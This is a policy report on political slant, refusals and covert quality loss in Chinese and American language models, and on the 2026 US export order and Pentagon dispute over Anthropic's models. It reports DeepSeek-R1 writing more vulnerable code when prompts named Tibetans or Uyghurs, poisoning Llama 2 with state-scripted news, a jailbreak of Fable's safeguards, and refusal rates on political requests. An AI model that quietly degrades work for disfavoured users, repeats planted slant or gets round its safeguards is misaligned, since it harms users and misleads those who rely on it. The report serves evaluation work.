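The service also asked DeepSeek about Russia's attack on Ukraine without mentioning China, and about 80% of the answer was Chinese official talking points. DeepSeek's answer about Bucha, a town where Russian troops killed civilians in 2022, described reports of casualties, calls for investigation and China's support for peace. The model refused to say whether Russia had committed crimes there. It wrote "we" in an answer about the Donbas when giving China's view that no state should gain security by making another less secure. The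 service took this as a sign that the model was copying Chinese government statements.

The Bucha answer illustrates framing, because an analyst could check every sentence, find no error, and still not learn who killed the civilians. The service also noticed that answers became more evasive as the questions approached the present. DeepSeek was fairly neutral about Estonia regaining independence in 1991 and about the 2007 riots in Tallinn. Intelligence agencies mostly ask about current events, so a test that relied on history would make the model look safer than it is.

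The service did not report how many questions it asked, how it scored the answers or which version of DeepSeek it used. Its job includes warning Estonians about foreign threats, and it chose which answers to print. Its examples therefore show that the model can produce such answers, but not how often it does.

Another European test was more systematic but very small. CEPA, an American think tank, describes an audit in which the non-profit Policy Genome put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six models. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of its Russian answers endorsed the Kremlin's claims or added misleading details, which a buyer who tested only in English would have missed.

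### How answers change with the language

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has measured the effect of language on a larger scale. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It asked 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. It then counted how many misleading Communist Party talking points the model agreed with in each answer. On one set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 model agreed with 5% of the talking points in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Overall, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American models.

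Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI reported that the model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its question set since the DeepSeek test, so these figures do not show that Kimi was twice as slanted as the DeepSeek model.

CAISI had an interest in the result. It is instructed to compare American AI with adversaries' AI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek findings as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." American AI is also foreign to an Estonian or Australian buyer. CAISI tested only for the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, so an American model that repeated Washington's position on every question would still have scored well. But CAISI also published results that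 favoured Chinese companies, including Kimi's low scores on those talking points in languages other than Chinese, which makes its figures more credible. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro model covered only capability and cost, so its DeepSeek scores on party talking points are for models more than a year old.

The amount of slant changes between versions of a model. In June 2025 the China Media Project (2025), a group that studies Chinese media, cited data from the non-profit SpeechMap showing that R1-0528, the May update to R1, was DeepSeek's most strictly controlled model so far. An agency that had approved the original R1 in January would have needed to test the update too.

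The academic paper *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reached similar conclusions about DeepSeek. It compared R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news, each asked in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. R1's answers showed substantially more Chinese propaganda and anti-US sentiment. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, did much of the scoring, which could have favoured o3-mini-high, but people also assessed answers.

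American models also give more pro-Beijing answers in Chinese. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in Nature that tested four of them on the same political questions in Chinese and English. Raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. In a test of 37 countries, models also tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably in their own main language than in English.

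The Nature researchers also showed how this could happen without any decision by an American company. They identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in a public training dataset and found that state-coordinated media was influencing models through such data. They then further trained Llama 2, an older Meta model that had seen little or no such material, on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave a more pro-Beijing answer than the unaltered one nearly 80% of the time. After training on 64,000 items, it described China as democratic.

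An analyst might reasonably ask about Chinese politics in Chinese, hoping to draw on better local sources. With these models, she would also have gotten more of the Chinese government's view. Asking in both Chinese and English and comparing the answers is a precaution that takes little effort, although it doesn't tell her which answer is closer to the truth.

### Slant in models that other companies have adapted

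Some buyers will use Chinese AI without knowing it, because a company can download an open-weight model, retrain it and sell it under another name. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including several that had adapted Chinese models, and found that none was completely free of official Chinese messaging. They wrote it for the China Media Project with money from the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence campaigns.

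They distinguish "hard propaganda", such as a short statement that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times, from "soft propaganda", which looks like an ordinary answer but plays down criticism. For example, they asked DeepSeek how many children died when badly built schools collapsed in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. The answer gave no figure, on the grounds of avoiding speculation, and praised the government's swift response.

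The adapted models often gave balanced answers until the wording of the question changed slightly. Abeja, a Japanese company that had received government grants, built its model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The model described the disputed Senkaku Islands as held by Japan when the researchers used the Japanese name, but as Chinese when they added the Chinese name. NurAI, a Malaysian model based on DeepSeek's V3, gave a balanced answer to a question about Taiwan's history "as its own country", but a party slogan when the question contained the misspelling "it's own country".

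These examples show that retraining can hide a slant without removing it, but they do not show how much remains. The study was qualitative and gave no overall scores. A company could fail to be "completely free" because of one slanted answer or fifty. The researchers opened a new chat for each question and asked it three times when they doubted the first answer.

Retraining can also add another government's slant. A university in the United Arab Emirates adapted Qwen2.5. When asked about abuses in prisons that the UAE ran in Yemen, the adapted model gave the facts in English, but in Arabic it described the same information as unreliable.

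Some of the study's most striking evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers began a Qwen3 model's reasoning with a statement that it needed to remember what its training had taught it to say about China, then let the model continue. It listed rules such as keeping answers positive and avoiding criticism. CEPA calls such text "internal directives", but a language model asked to continue a list of rules will usually write some, whether or not its developers wrote any. The comparison with other countries is more informative. According to CEPA, the model's rules for the United States, Kenya and Belgium were to be neutral and objective, so it at least associated China with different treatment.

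In July 2026 a newer experiment seemed to contradict the Swedish-funded study. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported that CTGT, a San Francisco company, had trained a model on DeepSeek's output that did not inherit its censorship. When CTGT asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of them, while the new model answered that there was.

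CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla, gave more details in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. The company trained "student" models on examples generated by a "teacher", DeepSeek's V4 Flash. It wrote 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and one about a comparable subject elsewhere, such as China's Great Leap Forward and the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI models from different companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with 96 scores given by people. On the main political questions, DeepSeek's scores for the two subjects differed by about 45 points, far more than chance would explain. Every student stayed within one point of the model it had started from.

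But those starting models were American. CTGT used DeepSeek to teach financial reasoning to OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, with no examples about sensitive Chinese subjects. It had avoided importing a slant into an American model, whereas the headline suggested it had removed one from a Chinese model. The Swedish-funded study tested companies that began with Chinese weights, so both findings can be correct. CTGT sells specialised models and would benefit if customers worried less about this technique, although it says its products do not use Chinese models.

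An intelligence agency may be fairly safe training a model on DeepSeek's answers for a narrow task such as arithmetic. Using DeepSeek's answers to teach a model to assess Chinese military policy is much riskier, because the training examples would contain DeepSeek's slanted judgements.

*R1dacted* (2025) proposes several ways to remove censorship directly from DeepSeek-R1, and developers have published versions of the model that no longer refuse sensitive questions. Colville and colleagues found that these versions answered but kept the official framing. They also cite cases in which slant returned after someone compressed a retrained model to fit on a smaller computer. An agency would therefore have to repeat its tests on the exact copy it planned to use.

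### Refusals and silent loss of quality

Chinese models often refuse outright to answer politically sensitive questions. CEIAS, a research institute in Slovakia, describes a 2026 study in PNAS Nexus that put 145 such questions to nine models. The Chinese models refused 30–60% of the time, and the Western ones 0–3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their responses were shorter and less reliable, disputing the question's premise, leaving out key information or inventing facts.

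American models also refuse some requests to write political criticism. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up, tested ten commercial models from six companies, including DeepSeek. Its researchers worked from Australia, where such criticism is legal. Osmonbekov reports that the models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% of requests about five freer countries.

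Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Google's Gemini 3 Pro sometimes cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, but Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing. Commercial interests probably cannot explain this difference between two models from the same company, and nobody has shown that a government asked for it.

An agency can see these refusals, but it may not notice when a model accepts a task and does it badly. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, reported such a case in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code and varied details that should have made no difference, such as who the code was for.

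About 19% of R1's code was vulnerable to attack under neutral conditions, according to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code when prompts touch on topics China considers politically*. When the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%, or about eight more flawed programs in every hundred. Some headlines reported the largest relative increase, "50%", which sounds much worse.

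In one test, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community centre with an administrator's page that anyone could open. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* reports that the fault disappeared when the researchers made the same request for a neutral organisation. Websites for football fan clubs also had fewer severe faults, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. R1 refused 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, even though it had planned a suitable answer in its written reasoning.

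CrowdStrike suggested that the cause might be "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to behave one way changes its behaviour on apparently unrelated tasks. If R1 learned to treat certain names as bad, it might have produced worse work when they appeared. CrowdStrike did not conclude that anyone had told R1 to sabotage Tibetans. It also warned that the names did not make the code insecure every time and that other suppliers' models might have similar weaknesses, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports. CrowdStrike benefits from such findings because it sells protection against insecure software, but these caveats go against its commercial interest in blaming a Chinese company that competes with its American customers' suppliers.

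Code is convenient for such a test because researchers can check whether a password page works. To find out whether a model translated intercepts from Tibet less carefully than those from elsewhere, an agency would need linguists to translate many of both.

### The same policy with four different supporters

In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) tested whether a model judges a policy differently depending on who supports it. He wrote two deliberately dull proposals, one for a shared digital customs platform to help small businesses with export paperwork and one for a shared platform on which public agencies could warn each other about cyberattacks. Both offered technical help and left national powers unchanged.

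Each proposal ended with a sentence saying that the United States, the European Union, China or Russia supported it. Chupilkin assigned the supporter at random and asked the model to rate the policy from 0 (strong opposition) to 100 (strong support). He ran each combination of policy and supporter ten times on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek Chat, which gave 80 ratings per model. He then repeated the experiment, asking for a short justification with each rating. The table gives the average ratings across both policies, first without a justification and then with one.

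| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 → 82.2 | 78.6 → 82.5 | 66.6 → 70.2 | 63.2 → 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 → 72.0 | 72.0 → 72.0 | 54.5 → 53.9 | 56.9 → 49.4 |
| Gemini | 85.0 → 85.0 | 83.0 → 81.2 | 49.9 → 69.2 | 36.2 → 52.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 → 74.8 | 83.5 → 74.5 | 84.8 → 61.5 | 81.0 → 47.8 |

When they gave only a number, the three American models rated a policy at least 12 points lower, on average, when China or Russia supported it than when a Western power did. GPT-5 lowered its ratings of the customs and cyber platforms by similar amounts. Claude Sonnet rated the customs platform only 8 points lower with Chinese support than with American support, and 1 point lower with Russian support, but the gap for the cyber platform was nearly 30 points for both countries. Gemini rated even the customs platform much lower when either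 country supported it.

DeepSeek rated policies almost the same whoever supported them until Chupilkin asked it for reasons. Its average rating then fell by 33 points for Russian-backed policies and by 23 for Chinese-backed ones. Its reasons included that Russian backing "may signal ulterior motives" and that Chinese backing might raise concerns about data sharing. A Chinese company's model thus marked down policies because China supported them, so a model does not always favour its supplier's country.

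Asking for reasons had the opposite effect on Gemini, which became less harsh towards China and Russia. Such shifts are a problem for intelligence agencies, whose standards require analysts to explain their judgements. If an agency tested a model by collecting only scores and then used it to write reasoned assessments, the model's leanings might be quite different from those the agency had measured. Chupilkin recommends testing models both with and without a request for reasons. He also warns that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its score.

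The experiment was small, covering two mild policies and one version of each model, and Chupilkin does not claim that the exact gaps would appear elsewhere. But the differences for the American models are too large and consistent to be due to chance. They could affect ordinary analysis, because most reports on foreign affairs name the countries involved. If an agency asked one of these models to assess a ceasefire plan, the model might rate it lower merely because Beijing had endorsed it, and the analyst would not see the reason for the lower rating.

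### When a difference between countries is an error

Chupilkin does not think every gap in his results is a mistake. Given Russia's record of cyberattacks, a government would have good reason to hesitate before using a Russian-backed platform to share warnings about them. He objects that the models added this consideration without being asked and did not disclose how much weight they gave it. A low rating for a Russian-backed customs form is harder to defend.

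A tester needs a standard for the correct answer before calling a difference an error. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) used equal treatment as their standard in *Poli-Bias*. They wrote 61 invented scenarios about war crimes, aggression and other breaches of international law, then swapped the attacker and the victim. No other facts changed, so the legal analysis should have stayed the same. They gave 800 such pairs to each of seven open-weight models from the United States, Europe and China.

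Claude Opus 4.5 scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for unequal treatment. The researchers checked its scores against a second AI judge, two people, and a version that hid the countries' names. They also included invented countries and real ones with no recent conflict, to measure how much a model's answers varied anyway. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension more unequally than these comparison countries. The gap ranged from 0.5 points for Google's Gemma to 2.1 for one of Alibaba's two Qwen3.5 models. For six of the seven models, it was largest in loaded or neutral wording.

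Both Qwen models were especially uneven about China. They also rejected a scenario as untrue or impossible for one country, but not for the other, in 22% and 14% of pairs involving tension or conflict, compared with under 3% for the other models. The researchers accept that learned ideas about plausibility, rather than loyalty, could explain part of the gap. For example, a model might accept a scenario in which a large country invades its small neighbour but reject the reverse.

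Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, argue that although people deserve equal treatment, states behave differently, so an accurate model should describe them differently. They compared four models with 722 records from the UN Security Council. In one test, each model had to vote as a permanent member on 66 draft resolutions that had failed. All four models made the United States, Britain and France more supportive of these drafts than they had been. Only OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini made China and Russia much more hostile than they had been.

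The recorded votes make this a good test because they show what each country did. Another test is much less convincing. The researchers took about 650 resolutions that had passed, told the model that one permanent member had vetoed each, and asked which member was most likely to have done so. Mistral's model named Russia 584 times and never named Britain. The researchers count this as bias because nobody had vetoed any of the resolutions. But Russia has cast more vetoes than any other member in recent decades, so a sensible forecaster who must name the single most likely country will often name Russia. GPT-4o-mini, an American model, named the United States most often.

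Choi and colleagues also had to invent a standard for questions such as which country is more "uncooperative". They based it on votes on failed drafts, and by that standard China ranked first for maintaining international peace and security. All four models, including Alibaba's, ranked China lower, so they counted as biased against it. An analyst in Taipei would probably question the standard, though a Chinese diplomat might accept the result.

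One of the first large tests, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (March 2025), gave seven models 400 invented crises and asked what a state should do. The models often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The paper states that the test had no correct answers and so measured preferences, not accuracy. *Hawkish AI?*, by Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan, later found DeepSeek-V3 about as inclined to escalate as the more aggressive American and Chinese models in the first study. Suppliers have since replaced all of these models, so the studies are now useful mainly for their method.

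An agency can test for slant against a better standard than most academics have. It can give a model old raw reporting on cases where the outcome is now known, such as military exercises that did or did not become invasions, and check whether the model's estimates were less accurate for some countries than for others. If the model overestimated the danger from Russia and underestimated the danger from an ally of the supplier, the agency would know that the estimates were wrong, not just that the model treated the two countries differently.

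### What the tests reveal about intent

The Estonian service concluded from DeepSeek's answers that Beijing aims to spread a distorted view of the world in the West. The answers alone cannot support that conclusion. DeepSeek might have repeated official statements because its training texts were full of them, because the company wanted to satisfy Chinese regulators, or because an official wanted to influence Estonians, and its paragraph about Bucha could have been the same in each case.

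Better evidence of intent comes from outside the tests. Companies that offer AI models to the public in China need approval from the internet regulator, which checks the models for political content, so some of the slant is deliberate, at least for Chinese users. Colville and colleagues also quote Chinese officials and scholars who hope that AI will spread China's message abroad. This makes foreign influence a plausible aim but does not show that anyone shaped a particular answer for that purpose.

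The evidence across languages is also mixed. A supplier trying to persuade foreigners would presumably slant its model most in the languages they use. Qwen3's answers fit that expectation, defending China's treatment of the Uyghurs more aggressively in English than in Thai or Hindi, but Kimi's slant was strongest in Chinese and almost absent in Spanish and Arabic.

The American results are just as hard to interpret. GPT-5's lower ratings for Chinese-backed policies could come from English-language news, from the people who rated its answers during training, or from a deliberate choice at OpenAI. Chupilkin lists several stages at which the effect could have arisen and leaves it to later research to determine which was responsible. Asking GPT-5 more questions would measure the gap more precisely but would not identify its cause.

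The Estonians and CAISI also tested publicly available models, so they would have missed a hidden instruction meant for a single customer. To look for one, an agency would have to run its own tests through the account its analysts use, with questions that the supplier could not easily recognise as a test.

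## American models withdrawn or restricted in 2026

An agency can test a foreign model for slant only while it has access to it. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, and the company switched both models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days and is the clearest case so far of a supplier's government cutting off AI that customers abroad were already using. By then Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use the company's models without two limits Anthropic had set.

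### The export order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same system. Fable has safeguards that Mythos partly lacks, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The safeguards exist partly because the system can find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic had released Fable to the public that week but allowed only selected organisations to use Mythos, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (ABC News, 2026).

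Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order in a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. He required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered an official in London, a Canadian on a work visa in New York and Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter from a copy seen by Bloomberg.

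Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department sends to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is the power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American products from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

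The law firm Mayer Brown describes this use of the law as novel. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

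One cabinet member signed a letter, and the models were unavailable that night. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). A foreign government that depends on an American model should therefore not expect a long official process to give it warning.

Anthropic disabled the models for Americans too because it could not block only foreigners at such short notice. Nationality is much harder to check than location. Greenberg Traurig notes that many requests reach a model through other companies' software or automated agents, so the supplier may not know who is asking. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so customers could keep working with a somewhat weaker model if their software did not depend on the newest one.

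### The reasons each side gave

The letter did not explain what had prompted it. White House adviser David Sacks said on X that a trusted testing partner had found a "jailbreak" (a way around Fable's safeguards) that exposed Mythos's cyber capabilities. Priyandita, in *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports Sacks's account that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Amazon raised the alarm and that the administration believed Anthropic did not respond seriously. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

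Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a very different account, saying the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It argued that recalling a model over a flaw like this would stop every leading developer from releasing new ones.

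Outsiders cannot easily tell who was right about the danger. Anthropic had just filed for a stock market listing and had an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor. But the order did not fit the stated problem well, because it left Americans legally free to use Fable, and an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. Officials may have chosen export law, which applies to foreigners, because it let them act within a day.

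### How the order ended

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. According to Mayer Brown, these were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Axios reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable stayed under the original controls.

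He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and address them;
- work with the US government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the US government.

Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic had also strengthened Fable's defences against jailbreaks, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

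The reporting condition matters to a foreign intelligence agency even when the model works normally. Anthropic was already keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. An agency's questions reveal what it is worried about, and some of its legitimate work, such as analysing an adversary's malware, could look malicious to a supplier. Nobody has reported that Anthropic passed a foreign government's questions to Washington. But an agency considering such a model would need to know which of its queries the supplier keeps and who decides what counts as malicious.

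### What allies lost

The order did not exempt allies. It treated British and Australian officials the same as Chinese ones, although the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. TechPlay's *Anthropic AI Model Mythos breached classified US systems within hours* reported that the institute and the other Five Eyes governments lost access. TechPlay is a weak source for this, but its claim is consistent with the wording of Lutnick's letter. TechPlay also reported that the order did not cover Mythos Preview, an earlier version.

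The known damage was mainly to cyber defence. Axios reported that the loss had stunted allies' capabilities, and within a week more than 100 American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter asking the US government to lift the restrictions. But many governments had little access to lose. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that a small group, including the European Union, had been offered access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's cyber models, while most of the world had none. No allied intelligence service has publicly linked a late or mistaken assessment to the order.

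In June 2026, these allies lost the models because of a dispute between the US government and an American company, not because Washington was punishing them. When the United States cut off New Zealand in 1985 and Ukraine in 2025, both governments at least knew what it wanted from them. In 2026, a government could have done everything Washington asked and still lost the models, so good relations with the supplier state are only partial protection.

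The research firm Gartner said it was the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). A White House spokesman replied that the administration was balancing innovation against security concerns that affected allies too. Some European legislators called the American power to block models a "kill switch". Brookings argued that the embargo labelled allies as adversaries and would encourage them to treat the United States as one. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* argued that Europe could have anticipated the restrictions because American export controls had affected it before.

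### What British MPs concluded

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* on 7 July 2026, a week after the Anthropic order ended. The inquiry had begun in April 2025 and mostly concerned health, quantum technology and space, so the committee used the order as a late and striking example. It did not investigate the order's effect on British intelligence.

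The committee concluded that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for technologies important to its economy and security, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026). It mainly criticized the government's idea of sovereignty as leverage, which holds that Britain does not need to own every part of a technology as long as it controls some part that other countries need. Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reports that the committee thought the June order had exposed the shortcomings of this approach.

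Leverage helped New Zealand after 1985, when its partners still wanted its listening stations. It works best when there is time to bargain, and there was none in June. It could still help a country win an exemption later. Lutnick began granting exemptions after two weeks, but the first organisations he approved were American.

The committee asked ministers to define technological sovereignty and to explain how they would balance domestic capability against reliance on trusted partners, according to Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty*. The government had resisted listing Britain's sovereign capabilities, citing national security. The committee doubted that this secrecy kept much from Russia or China, and thought it left British companies "in the dark".

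Two days later the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, told the Commons that the order was a "watershed moment" that proved there was a kill switch. She said the government's framework for deciding which technologies to own, which to develop with partners and which to buy was too general to guide decisions, according to the transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026). That criticism also applies to intelligence, where "AI" is too broad a category for such a choice, because an agency may be able to buy help with foreign newspapers but need its own means of translating intercepts.

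### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over contract terms. Anthropic signed a $200 million agreement with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes most of the following dates from the later court opinion.

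| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demands that he accept all lawful uses by 27 February |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using its products; Hegseth calls it a supply-chain risk |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes the designation formally |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
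| 27 August | A federal judge in San Francisco strikes down one designation |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds another, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

A supply-chain risk designation lets the government keep a company's products out of its systems. The Pentagon relied on two laws that Congress had written to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries, and it had never used the label against an American company, according to Quartz (2026). Hegseth at first went further, saying that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic (Venable, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, 2026). Amodei read the formal designation as covering only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts (Reuters, *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*,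 2026).

The Pentagon depended heavily on Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that, until shortly before the designation, Anthropic had supplied the only AI system able to run in the department's classified cloud. A source told Reuters that the military was using the technology in operations in Iran. The department therefore gave itself six months to replace Anthropic, even though it had just called the company a security risk. A smaller government might need longer, or might have no comparable model approved for secret material.

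The dispute seems to have reached signals intelligence in June. Nextgov, an American news site, reported in a headline that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 "amid Anthropic supply chain dispute". The headline appears beside the site's report on the end of the export order, Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so the March removal order would be enough to explain the loss. If the headline is right, an American intelligence agency lost an American model because of its own government's decision. It isn't publicly known which teams lost the model or what they had been using it for.

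### Who should decide how a state uses a model

Anthropic's case rests partly on a company's ordinary freedom to decline work it thinks is wrong or too dangerous for its product. The company probably also knows the product's weaknesses better than the buyer does. The contract also included Anthropic's limits, so the Pentagon could see them before it signed.

Hegseth argued that soldiers should not be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026). There is a serious argument behind the insult. In a democracy, voters can remove the people who order military operations, and legislatures and courts decide which operations are lawful, but nobody elects a software company. If the company's terms are vague, a commander may not know until the middle of an operation whether the company considers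 a use forbidden.

These arguments are partly compatible, since a supplier can be entitled to refuse and a state can be right not to depend on a supplier that might. Judge Rita Lin's ruling of 27 August roughly followed this reasoning. It allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but not to use the dispute to cut Anthropic off from other agencies and from contractors' unrelated work (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The administration was divided over what should follow. A week later, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklisting despite comments by Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

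Ruling on the other law, a majority of the appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence that they are hostile, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects that it will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, the Pentagon could still exclude Claude under the law the appeals court had considered.

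Foreign governments have less say over such terms. The disputed surveillance limit protected Americans, so people elsewhere would have to rely on other terms. If the supplier state forces a company to change its rules, a foreign customer that chose the model partly for those rules may end up with different ones.

### Limits on satellite imagery

Companies that sell satellite photographs have withheld them for decades, sometimes by choice and sometimes because their government wanted them to. In October 2001, as the United States began bombing Afghanistan, it bought exclusive rights to pictures of the country from Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial satellite. This left nothing for other customers to buy, so the government did not have to order the satellite's owner to refuse them. The news site Semafor reported that the American company Planet Labs restricted some of its images of Gaza during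 the early weeks of the 2023 war.

The longest-running limit concerns Israel. A 1996 law stops American companies from selling satellite pictures of the country that are more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. For more than twenty years, the limit was about two metres of ground per pixel. American regulators reduced it to 40 centimetres in 2020 because buyers could already get sharper pictures from foreign companies.

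An agency at least knows when a supplier has withdrawn a model, just as it knows when it cannot buy a photograph.

### What a buyer can do instead

A government has four main alternatives to using a single foreign model on the supplier's computers. Each reduces dependence but leaves some of the risks in place.

| Option | Risks it removes or reduces | Risks that remain | Cost in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
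| Foreign company's weights on the buyer's computers | Sudden cut-off, hidden instructions, unannounced updates | Trained slant and refusals; contractual limits; loss of support | The copy falls behind if updates stop |
| Open-weight model | The same, and most supplier control over use | Trained slant, refusals or backdoors | Usually weaker than the best closed models |
| Several suppliers | Refusal, failure or slant by one company | An order from a government that controls them all; shared training data | Small if the substitute is good, but more testing |
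| National model | Foreign orders and foreign companies' terms | Slant from shared data; domestic political pressure; foreign chips | Potentially the largest |

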